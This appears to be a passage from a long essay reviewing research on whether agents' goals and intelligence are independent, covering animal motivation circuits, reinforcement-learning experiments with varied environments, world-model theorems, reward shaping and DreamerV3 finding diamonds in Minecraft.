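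How much an agent needs extra motives also depends on its environment. A bird that plans three steps ahead is seriously handicapped in these corridors, but would not be in a world where food was never more than three steps away. If an agent's environment becomes more demanding while its abilities stay the same, extra motives become more useful. A complex environment can therefore favour both complex goals and intelligence, so it could confound the relationship between them.

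But better planning and extra motives can partly substitute for each other. A lineage that moves into a complex habitat might evolve more curiosity, or it might become clever enough to need less. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because Singh, Sorg and their colleagues fixed the learner's abilities before searching for its reward, whereas evolution can change both. Complex goals may also have disadvantages. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton include this possibility in a model of how concern for others evolves.

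People are a difficult case for the idea that motives substitute for intelligence, because they are the most intelligent animals and also seem to have the most complex goals. This may be because human environments consist largely of other humans, so planning has become harder as people have become better at it. Learned wants could also explain why people's goals are complex, without those goals making up for limits in planning. It is also unclear how closely a simulated bird's reward corresponds to anything in a person, and de Font-Reaulx (2026) notes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that what a reward function corresponds to in us, if anything, remains an open question.

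### Motivation in the vertebrate brain

The motivational circuits of vertebrates are much more similar than one might expect from their differences in intelligence. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 500 million years ago. Like mammals, they have a hypothalamus, which helps to regulate bodily needs, and basal ganglia, which help to select actions under the influence of dopamine. Some of the chemistry is similar too. Neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule in the brain, increases feeding in goldfish, chickens and rats.

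Apes and ravens can solve problems that lampreys cannot, so intelligence has evidently increased a great deal in some lineages without a wholly new set of basic drives. This makes it less likely that basic drives hold intelligence back. Vertebrates have also spread from the sea floor to forests and deserts with much of the same motivational machinery, which limits how much the environment can have acted as a confounder through those drives. If complex habitats have made vertebrates' goals more complex, much of the change is probably in what they learn to want and how they trade one want against another.

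The shared circuits also count somewhat against the idea that less intelligent animals need more motives. If limited planning generally led to extra inherited drives, we might expect lampreys to have elaborate motivational systems that apes lack, and none are known. But animals with similar anatomy can still have different goals, because a shared circuit can respond to different things in different species, or respond more strongly, as the chickadees' urge to hide food suggests. And all these animals inherited the basic circuits from a common ancestor, so they are not independent cases.

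*What Predictive Brains Inherit* (Gómez-Sena, 2026 preprint) treats emotion as a way of deciding what matters when many signals, actions and outcomes compete. It predicts that emotional complexity depends on the range of things an animal has to respond to, rather than the size of its brain. An animal with a small brain and a varied life could therefore have more complex emotions than a larger-brained animal with a uniform one. This prediction could help separate the effect of the environment on motivation from the effect of intelligence.

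To test this, Gómez-Sena proposes counting the chemical systems that an animal's brain can use independently to adjust its activity. Biologists would compare that count with group size, breadth of diet, how far ahead the animal must plan its foraging and how much care it gives its young, after adjusting for the number of neurons. Nobody has yet reported such a test. It might be difficult among vertebrates alone, because they share the main systems, including those that use dopamine and serotonin. The count would also measure goals only indirectly, since one system can serve many wants.

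Gómez-Sena calls this the claim in the preprint most open to refutation. If neuron number explained the differences in emotional complexity and the demands of an animal's life added nothing, this account of emotion would be wrong.

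## Experiments that keep the objective and change the environment

Programmers can train agents with an identical reward in different worlds. This comes close to giving two animals exactly the same goal and choosing where each one lives, which nobody can do. In the table of 100 invented agents, it amounts to comparing the two cells in the top row, where every agent has a simple goal. If simple goals were enough to keep agents unintelligent, a richer world would not make them more intelligent.

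Agents usually improve at whatever they practise, so a high score in the training world is weak evidence of intelligence. The more informative experiments test agents in situations they haven't met before.

### A plain reward on rough ground

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies to travel along a track: a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, a four-legged body, and a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom. The reward depended mainly on forward speed, with small terms that discouraged wasted effort and, depending on the body, poor posture, falling or straying from the middle of the track. Each body had the same reward on every course.

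A computer generated a new course for each attempt, with hurdles, gaps, platforms, walls or rough ground. The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to turn left and right around walls, and to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to go around. The reward had no term for jumping, crouching or choosing a route.

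Heess and colleagues also tested whether training on rich terrain prepares an agent for unfamiliar conditions. They trained some agents on flat ground and others on hurdles, then changed the friction of the ground, added rubble, altered the strength of the joints or tilted the track. The agents trained on hurdles tended to cope better, in some cases much better. But the comparison used representative agents rather than averages over many, and locomotion under altered conditions is only a small part of intelligence.

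A second experiment bears more directly on the original suspicion about simple goals, because agents rewarded only for finishing a task failed completely in one world and succeeded after training in another. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) gave an agent 100 points each time it finished a task, such as combining lettuce and carrots into a salad, and nothing for partial progress. The agent trained in one long run on a small grid, and nobody moved it back to the start when it got stuck. Whatever world they trained in, all agents were tested in the same 100 static worlds, where nothing moved or grew by itself.

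Agents trained in a static world often ended up in corners and solved none of the salad tests. Regularly returning the agent to a starting position raised the success rate to only 12 per cent. Training in a world that changed by itself raised it from 0 to 70 per cent, and combining such changes with regular returns raised it to 95 per cent. The agents from static worlds did worst even though the test worlds resembled the ones they had trained in.

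The changing worlds may have helped by giving agents more to learn from, rather than by demanding more thought. An agent stuck in a corner still saw new situations when vegetables sprouted nearby or a deer wandered past, so it sometimes earned a reward. But agents did worse when things moved or grew with a probability of 0.5 at each step than when the probability was 0.1, so too much change was harmful. Co-Reyes and colleagues also added a reward for exploration in the static world, like the simulated bird's novelty bonus. In a task that involved making an axe from wood and metal, agents with this bonus still struggled, while agents without it learned well in a changing world.

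### Which features of a world help

An environment can be made richer in many ways, some of which help much more than others. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained agents of the same basic design to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". The agents learned to lift ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed. In the test, they had to put the other seven there.

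| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the seven other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, seen whole from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, with a view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Three-dimensional room, seen from the agent's position | 99% | 63% |

The agents in the first and last rows looked equally capable in training. A 23-point gap appeared only when they had to combine familiar actions and objects in new ways.

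Most of that gap disappeared when Hill and colleagues centred the grid agent's view on the agent. It then saw 25 squares at a time instead of 81, but further experiments showed that hiding part of the grid didn't produce the same benefit on its own. Hill and colleagues think it helped that the agent always appeared in the same place in its own view. If so, much of the apparent benefit of a three-dimensional world came from the agent's viewpoint and not from the world's complexity.

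The number of objects used in training also mattered. Agents learned to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects, where a random choice would be right half the time. With new objects, agents trained on 6 objects were right only 40 per cent of the time, so they usually went to the object they were supposed to avoid. Agents trained on 40 objects were right 60 per cent of the time, and those trained on 100 were right 78 per cent of the time. Accuracy in training fell from 100 to 91 per cent over the same range. However, more objects also meant more instructions. The objective, "do what the instruction asks", is still short, but an agent that can follow 100 instructions could be said to have more goals than one that can follow six.

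In another test, an agent that could walk up to two objects identified new combinations of colour and shape perfectly, while a network that saw a single still image was right 80 per cent of the time. But the network learned from correct answers instead of rewards, so the comparison changed the training objective as well as the environment.

Video games allow a stricter comparison, because a computer can generate thousands of levels with the same scoring rules. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built 16 such games and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but badly on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Every agent practised for 200 million steps, so the improvement on new levels must have come from the variety of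 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also had agents play a fixed sequence of levels, starting again from the first level after each failure. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This setup resembles how researchers trained the well-known Atari agents. An agent trained this way can look narrow even though training with the same scoring rule on more varied levels would have taught it to play unfamiliar ones.

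Each of these agents could still play only one game, so the experiment doesn't show that variety within a game leads to intelligence outside it. The agent also needs a large enough network to learn from the variety. The smallest network that Cobbe and colleagues tried almost completely failed to learn.

### Why very simple and chaotic patterns teach little

Prediction is an even simpler objective than a game score, since it is the same for any kind of data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used it to test how the complexity of data affects what a model learns. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on elementary cellular automata, the rows of on-off cells that Hernández-Orallo had used to grade environments. Each copy saw successive rows from a single automaton and had to predict a later row.

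Every copy had the same objective and every automaton had an equally short rule; only the patterns differed. Some rules soon make the whole row uniform, and others produce a repeating cycle. Chaotic rules produce patterns that look random, while a few rules produce intricate structures that are neither regular nor random.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the inner layers of each copy and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks, so success depended heavily on whether the frozen layers already did something useful. The tasks were to predict how coloured shapes would change on a grid (in an easy and a hard version), to predict moves in strong players' chess games, and to find the best moves in Nim, a game of removing objects from heaps.

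The models tended to do better when the automaton's patterns were more complex. The correlation was 0.73 for the easy shapes, 0.39 for the hard ones, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. The chess score was final accuracy. The other scores measured how quickly a model reached a certain accuracy, so they are evidence of faster learning more than of greater eventual ability.

A model learns little from a very simple pattern because it can predict the pattern with a trick that is useless for chess. Rule 179, for example, produces a pattern that repeats every two rows, so a model can copy the row before last. Inspection showed that the trained model had focused on every other row. Once such a trick works, the model makes almost no errors, so training has almost nothing left to correct.

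Models trained on more complex patterns made more use of the ten most recent rows, even though the current row and the rule completely determine the next one. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that these models learned a more elaborate method than the task required, and that this method was useful for other tasks. They also shuffled the order of the rows, which left each row as complex as before but destroyed the pattern's development from one row to the next. Models trained on the shuffled rows took much longer to learn the easy task.

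Several chaotic rules also produced poor results on the harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare this to training on noise, where a model finds no pattern it could apply elsewhere. That explanation is incomplete, because chaotic automata follow exact rules. Under rule 150, one of the rules that produced poor results, a cell is on whenever an odd number of the three cells above it are on. A model that learned this rule could predict every row with one short formula, and a model that missed it would do no better than it would on noise. In either case, training would do little to make the model learn anything else.

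The useful patterns therefore lie between the two extremes, where a model can keep improving for a long time by finding more regularities. But the evidence that chaotic patterns are less useful comes from a handful of rules, and is weaker than the evidence that models learn little from very simple patterns.

### One short objective and most of the written world

Large language models are the most important case of a simple objective in a complex environment. In the first and longest stage of their training, called pretraining, a model receives text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training reduces the total

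*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-two logarithms, a token that the model thought had a one-in-two chance adds 1 to the total, and one that it gave a chance of 1 in 1,024 adds 10.

The formula would be the same if the text were the letter "a" repeated a billion times. A model could then reduce its total almost to zero by always predicting another "a", and would learn nothing more. Ordinary text has no such shortcut. Adding up the items on an invoice helps a model predict the final figure, and working out what the previous lines of a computer program do helps it predict the next line.

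After pretraining and some further training, language models can write programs, translate between languages and solve difficult problems in mathematics. This suggests that a short objective is not enough to keep a system unintelligent. Size and computing power also matter, but even a very large model trained with vast computing power would not learn arithmetic if its data were a billion copies of one letter.

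A model trained on ordinary text might simply be absorbing human intelligence, because the text contains facts and arguments that people have already worked out. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether data without any human content could help. They generated patterns on a grid of 144 cells, each in one of ten states, using a randomly chosen neural network as the rule for updating the cells. Each sequence had its own rule, which a model could infer only from that sequence. They trained language models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to predict these patterns first, and then trained them on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

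The patterns amounted to only 164 million tokens. The models that began with them finished with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, and reached the other models' final level up to 1.6 times as fast. They also did better than models that began with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that early in training a model learns mostly superficial regularities from text, whereas it has to infer an unfamiliar rule from each pattern.

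Reasoning improved less evenly. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On a more varied set of tasks, with four attempts at each, it rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent.

More complexity wasn't always better. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink the data. Models later trained on web text benefited most from the least compressible patterns, those that shrank to more than 50 per cent of their original size. For computer code, which is more regular, patterns that shrank to between 30 and 40 per cent worked best. So the best training environment depends partly on the kind of data the model will handle later, and not only on how complex the environment is.

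### More training worlds for language models

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to make language models better at solving problems or carrying out tasks, usually by rewarding success. Several recent studies have kept this kind of reward and changed the number or nature of the training environments.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 small environments, each of which can generate unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, completing a Sudoku or finding a route through a network. A program checks each answer and determines the reward. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, and otherwise kept the training the same. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training.

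All four models did better with each larger set of environments. Those trained in only one environment did worst, but a lack of fresh problems can't explain this, because even a single environment never ran out of new ones.

Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train a model that had stopped improving much on its original data. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points, even though it used more than three times as much computing. The original data already included about 136,000 problems from several subjects, so the new environments added something that a large and fairly varied collection lacked.

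The objective in these experiments is constant only when stated generally, as "Give an answer that passes the check." Each environment has its own check, and fully describing 256 checks takes much more text than describing one. The models trained in more environments therefore had more criteria for success to learn, as well as more kinds of problem.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that use software tools over several steps. Its researchers trained models of three sizes in 50, 75 or 85 environments, and scores rose with the number of environments at every size. They describe diminishing returns, because scores rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be expected to be smaller even if each new environment were equally useful.

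The number of environments doesn't capture how they differ. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. They rated each environment by how much information the model had to process at each step and how hard it was to plan a successful series of actions.

| Training environment | Information at each step | Difficulty of planning | Success in other environments |
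|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | High | Low | Medium |
| Box-pushing puzzle | High | High | High |
| Household tasks | Low | Medium | Low |
| Laboratory tasks | Medium | High | High |

Realism mattered less than one might expect. Training on the box-pushing puzzle prepared the model better for the laboratory than training in the household did, even though the household tasks closely resemble the laboratory ones. But four environments are too few to establish that either rating explains the results.

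Liu and colleagues therefore changed one of the two features directly, adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what the model saw during training while keeping the task the same. This consistently improved its results in other environments. In their early experiments, training in a single environment had made the model worse elsewhere, so probably much of the improvement came from the model losing less of what it already knew.

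This is unusually good evidence about the environment, since neither the goal nor the way to achieve it had changed. It is also a problem for the measures described earlier, because the additional information had no bearing on the goal, so it lay outside the effective environment and left the relevant information unchanged. Yet the model had to learn to pick out what mattered, and this apparently helped it elsewhere. A training environment can therefore make an agent more general without making its goal more demanding.

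### A case where variety led to smaller networks

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, describe a growing consensus that "intelligence is only as general as its environment requires". But when a larger brain carries a penalty, evolution can produce less capable agents in a more varied environment.

In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke evolved the neural networks of simulated foragers on a grid of 400 squares. Agents gained a point for eating food and lost one for eating poison. Each life had one to four seasons, each with its own colours for food and poison. Agents learned during their lives, and the most successful tenth of each generation produced the next, with random changes to their networks. The researchers ran 20 trials of 400 generations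 for each number of seasons.

When larger networks carried no penalty, the number of seasons made no significant difference to network size. In a second set of runs, agents lost more points at each step if their networks were larger. An agent with a network twice the original size lost one extra point per life, the value of one piece of food. In these runs, more seasons led to smaller networks, with a rank correlation of −0.43. Networks from worlds with four seasons were significantly smaller than those from worlds with one or two.

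Agents in worlds with more seasons had smaller networks, which contradicts the cognitive buffer hypothesis that large brains evolved because they help animals cope with change. Heesom-Green and colleagues favour the expensive brain hypothesis, under which a species can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less elsewhere. Agents in worlds with more seasons also ate less, and in a mediation analysis this accounted for a significant part of the reduction in network size.

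The explanation fits animals better than it fits the simulation. A starving animal can't maintain a large brain, but these agents stayed alive and kept acting however little they ate. A larger network carried the same penalty for a well-fed agent as for a hungry one. Perhaps the extra connections brought in less additional food when there were more seasons.

Agents may also have needed little flexibility to cope with the seasons. The seasons came in the same order in every life, and no colour changed from marking food to marking poison within a run. An agent could do well by learning or inheriting a longer list of colours to eat and avoid, without working out which season it was. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier point out that evolution may favour innate behaviour when conditions stay the same from one generation to the next, and here the cycle of seasons stayed the same.

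The smaller networks were not clearly less capable, either. In each world, agents penalized for network size ate about as well as those with larger, unpenalized networks. So the experiment shows that variety can lead to smaller networks under the same foraging reward, but not that it makes agents less intelligent. It gives some support to one explanation of the lizards from changeable climates, that the drawbacks of a larger brain may outweigh its benefits. In the experiments with trained agents, by contrast, the researchers fixed the size of the network in advance, so a demanding world couldn't shrink it.

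### Practice, easier lessons and learned goals

Complex environments often give agents more practice as well as more variety. Cobbe and colleagues kept the amount of practice equal by fixing the number of training steps. Zhang and colleagues instead stopped training each model once its predictions on new data stopped improving, and models needed more data to reach that point when the patterns were more complex. The models that did best on chess and Nim had therefore probably trained for longer, which could explain some of their advantage.

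A varied environment can also act as a curriculum, with easy problems that prepare the agent for hard ones. An agent that meets only tall hurdles will almost never clear one by luck, so it has little success to learn from. Heess and colleagues compared a course that mixed high and low hurdles at random with one where the hurdles gradually got higher. The walker trained on the second course improved faster on both low and high test hurdles. In one task from Co-Reyes and colleagues, the agent at first met some deer that walked towards it. Once it had caught those, only deer that ran away were left. Agents that had learned this way became better hunters in the original world.

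Cobbe and colleagues found that once the set of levels was big enough, adding more even improved their agents' training scores, although one might expect more levels to be harder to master. They attribute the improvement to a curriculum that arises by itself, because some levels are easier than others and skills learned on them carry over.

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of a curriculum separately from the number of environments. Their normal method makes the problems harder whenever a model gets at least 90 per cent of the current hardest ones right. They compared this with drawing problems from a fixed range of difficulty, using the same 256 environments. The fixed range included every level the models had reached under the normal method, but led to worse results. Adjusting the difficulty to the learner therefore helps in itself. It can't fully explain why 256 environments were better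 than one, because the single environment also adjusted its difficulty. It may explain part of the gap, since a larger set is more likely to contain something a model is ready to learn.

Practice and easy lessons also come from the training environment, so none of this shows that the simple reward caused the poor results. But a complex world that offers no easy first steps may leave an agent as helpless as the ones that got stuck in corners.

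A more serious difficulty is that these experiments fixed the training objective, which may differ from the agent's goal. A walker trained on hurdles could come to value a good place to land, as an animal comes to value a landmark on the way to food. A model that has learned to predict text may not want to predict text, or want anything. If richer environments give agents more complex goals under the same reward, those goals might account for part of the improvement. The researchers measured their agents' abilities but did not try to identify their goals.

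Even if every agent's goal did match its reward, success in more complex environments wouldn't show that goals make no difference. In the invented example, a complex environment helps agents with simple goals by the same amount whether or not a complex goal would also have helped them.

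## What changes when the goal varies and the environment does not

To measure a goal's direct effect, an experimenter would put agents with different goals in the same world. In the example of 100 invented agents, the experimenter would compare the two cells in one column.

A goal might make a difference in two ways. It affects how much an agent needs to know about its world, which researchers can study mathematically. The reward that trains the agent also affects how much feedback it gets while learning, and the evidence on this comes mostly from experiments.

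### What a goal lets an agent ignore

An agent that plans needs a model of its world, but the model can leave out anything that makes no difference to its plans. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. A planner typically begins with rough estimates of how much future reward each situation offers, and improves them by looking one step ahead. The new estimate for a situation *s* is

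*E*[*r* + *γv*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation and *v*(*s*′) is the old estimate for it. The number *γ* is less than 1 and gives later rewards less weight, and *E* is the average over everything that might happen next. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of estimates, if this calculation gives the same answer with either model. They can disagree about everything else.

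Suppose a house has ten features that can each be on or off, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. One feature is a lamp, and an agent's goal is for the lamp to be lit. The lamp sometimes goes out, and pressing a switch always relights it. If the other nine features have no effect on the lamp, an agent whose model has only 2 states, lamp on and lamp off, will choose as well as one that tracks all 1,024.

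Now suppose the house's other nine features are parts of the wiring. The switch works only when all nine are intact, and each can break and needs its own repair. The agent's goal is still just to have the lamp lit, but it can't ignore any of the ten features. If it ignored one of the wiring parts, it would sometimes press the switch without effect and not know what to repair.

Changing the goal therefore matters much more in the house where the lamp is independent of everything else. There, an agent that wants all ten features on has to keep track of ten things instead of one. When the lamp depends on the wiring, an agent that wants only the lamp on already has to keep track of all ten. "Everything on" is about as short to state as "lamp on", so the extra knowledge comes from how much of the house the goal involves, not the goal's length.

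Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this point. As the set of policies and estimates grows, fewer models give the right answers for all of them, until only the true model is left. In a world with 10 situations and 4 actions, a full model of how the world changes contains 9 × 10 × 4 = 360 independent numbers. If the model has to give the right answers for every policy and for five independent sets of estimates, at most 200 of those numbers remain free, and with ten independent sets, none do.

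An agent with many goals will usually need more sets of estimates than an agent with one. But a single goal can also require many, because planning produces a new set each time the agent looks another step ahead. Even for one goal, the world determines how much of the model the agent needs. In some worlds the new sets soon stop adding constraints and a partial model is enough, while in others they keep adding constraints until the agent needs the whole model.

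Ignoring irrelevant facts helps an agent most when it has little memory. Grimm and colleagues compared models built for value equivalence with models built to predict every change as accurately as possible, and limited the capacity of both. The tasks included navigating four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The models built for value equivalence generally led to better decisions, and on the first two tasks their advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. A small agent with a simple goal therefore has a reason to leave much of its world out of its model.

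The experiments tested each model only on the task it was built for, so they don't show how badly a tailored model would do on another. It might fail because, under the definition, two models can agree on every estimate that matters for the lamp and still disagree completely about the door. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes ignoring such irrelevant aspects as an advantage of the approach, and it is one for an agent that will only ever have one task.

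### Competence at many goals requires a model of the world

An agent that can carry out many different tasks needs to know much more about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent's behaviour must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a machine, opening it and replacing a part. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing the machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the largest number of subgoals the agent may have to complete in sequence.

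The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the chances of moving between them never change. It also assumes that the agent always has at least two actions to choose from, can see the complete state, and chooses without randomness.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance that any agent could have. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues then show how to use the agent's choices to estimate the probability *P* of any transition, which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

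√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The observer gives the agent a goal that requires it to step left or right, then push the door 100 times. If it steps left, the door must open at most 29 times for the agent to meet the goal. If it steps right, the door must open more than 29 times. The agent can't switch bets after its first step.

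A competent agent chooses the alternative more likely to succeed. If it steps right when the limit is 29 but left when the limit is 30, the door probably opens about 30 per cent of the time. The observer can repeat this for every action in every state, and so recover a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

The table gives the largest possible error for an event that really happens half the time.

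| Greatest depth of goal | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The error shrinks as the agent's competence or the depth of its goals increases. An agent that handles goals of depth 1,001 rather badly must know this probability about as well as one that handles goals of depth 101 very well. However, even a fairly capable agent can be ignorant of rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, an agent with 90 per cent competence at depth 101 could be wrong by about 0.005, nearly five times the true figure.

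Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the agents were competent enough on average that the method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem predicts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random and may see only part of the state, provided that it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that choose without randomness and see the whole state, competence at goals with just two alternatives is enough. There are far fewer of these goals than there are goals of the same depth overall, but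 their number still grows exponentially with depth.

In the extension to agents with limited senses, an agent might see the same thing in every state and still count as achieving a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without learning about anything hidden from it. Cifuentes also notes that the result for limited senses might not hold if the agent had to succeed quickly, because the best policy in the proof moves at random after its first action.

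### Why short-sighted agents escape

An agent whose goals end with its next action can choose perfectly without knowing how likely each action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are flawless. Suppose the agent wants a door to be open after one move, and can either push or pull. It needs to know only which is more likely to work, so it will push if pushing works 90 per cent of the time and pulling 80 per cent, and also if the figures are 20 and 10.

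A simple goal need not be short-sighted. "Open this door now" and "make as many paperclips as possible by the end of the century" are both simple goals, but only the second rewards planning. A bacterium that responds to rising sugar is dealing with its immediate situation, and could manage with very little knowledge of its world. If an agent with a simple goal knows little, the reason may be its short horizon rather than the simplicity of its goal.

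### What the theorem leaves open for a single goal

The goals in the theorem are tasks that the agent can carry out, and it needn't want to do any of them for their own sake. A person who would make paperclips for a million dollars each is competent at making paperclips without wanting them. Similarly, a machine that wanted only paperclips could be competent at thousands of tasks because each might help it get paperclips. Wide competence is close to what "intelligence" means here, so the theorem connects intelligence with knowledge, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent needs many or complex final goals.

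The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent with one long-range goal has a full model of its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer needs to know the best policies for several goals to determine the environment completely. With one goal, the observer sees only one set of choices. The agent in a corridor that always moves right towards food would behave the same way in many different worlds, even if the corridor were a thousand steps long.

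Other long-range goals require much more. An agent that wants to fill a warehouse with paperclips may next have to buy wire, mend a machine or arrange a delivery, depending on circumstances. If it is good at enough of these subgoals, much of the theorem's reasoning could apply to it. But it has no reason to practise the kind of task the proof relies on, such as having a door open at most 29 times in 100. It might understand wire, machines and deliveries very well and know almost nothing about birds. As with the lamp and the wiring, how much it understands would depend on how many parts of the world affect paperclips.

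Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could replace some explanations of how intelligence evolved. Biologists have proposed that particular mental abilities evolved because food supplies were uncertain or social lives were complicated. The tasks in the proof involve only a single agent navigating, but an agent that could do them all without practice would need a model that could support many of those abilities. If failing such tasks often meant death, selection could favour the model even in an environment with no special features.

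This is a good reason not to assume that only a social or unpredictable world can produce intelligence, but the environment is still part of the explanation. Animals face many multi-step tasks only if their niche presents them, and a cell in sugary water faces hardly any. The theorem also shows only that a competent agent's behaviour contains a model, not how evolution or training would produce such an agent or that the agent uses the model when it plans.

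### Rewards that come too rarely

An agent can also fail because its reward provides too little information. Suppose it has to make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and gets a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in every million attempts (4¹⁰). Until its first success, every attempt earns the same lack of reward, so ordinary trial and error gives it no reason to prefer one choice to another.

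If the agent also gets a reward after each correct choice, it needs about four attempts to discover each one. It will complete the sequence after about 40 attempts if it remembers what worked. Adding intermediate rewards is called reward shaping.

The first agent would look unintelligent because its reward is rare, though an observer might blame its simple goal. The walkers that learned to jump hurdles also had a simple reward, for forward speed, but they received it at almost every step. A complicated reward can also be rare, if it depends on meeting 50 conditions at once. The first agent may not even have the goal that its programmers intended, because it has never received the reward that was supposed to teach it.

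This difficulty gets worse in a complex world. An agent that wanders at random will soon come across its reward on a grid of a few dozen squares, but it might never do so in a large world with many objects and tools. An experimenter who compared the two could find that a simple goal worked well in the simple world and failed in the complex one, even though an agent that had learned enough could pursue it in both.

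Some critics of the orthogonality thesis use the video game Minecraft to argue that goals and intelligence are not independent in practice. They say an agent rewarded only for beating the game will fail, while one rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to win. They conclude that reinforcement learning favours some goals over others, whatever might be possible for an ideal design. The best-documented Minecraft results support part of this argument.

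### Finding a diamond in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player gathers materials and makes tools in a large three-dimensional world. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground. To get one, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better pickaxe, and then find and smelt iron for a third. Experienced players take about 20 minutes.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a program that learned to find diamonds without studying human play. It has three neural networks. One learns a model of the world, another estimates the value of possible outcomes, and the third chooses actions. The second and third networks learn from futures that the first one simulates.

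DreamerV3 was rewarded for collecting other items as well as the diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists 12 items that each earned 1 point the first time the agent got one in a game: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The agent also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each one recovered.

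Even with this reward, the agent had a good deal to work out. It earned nothing for a second log, although some tools need several, and nothing for exploring or digging downwards. But the list guided it along most of a route the designers already knew.

All ten copies of DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training they found one in only 0.4 per cent of games. If a trained agent succeeds that rarely, an untrained agent rewarded only for diamonds would probably go a very long time without finding one. The intermediate rewards were therefore plausibly essential. The published comparison can't show how much they helped, because every agent in it was trained with all 12 rewards.

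The comparison shows how much the learning method can matter when the reward and the world stay the same. The table gives the average score per game after 100 million steps.

| Learning program | Average score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 |

None of the other three programs found a diamond, although several strong ones got as far as the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 did much better than the weakest agent with the same 12 small rewards in the same world, so the weakest agent's poor result doesn't show that the rewards weren't enough or that the world was too hard.

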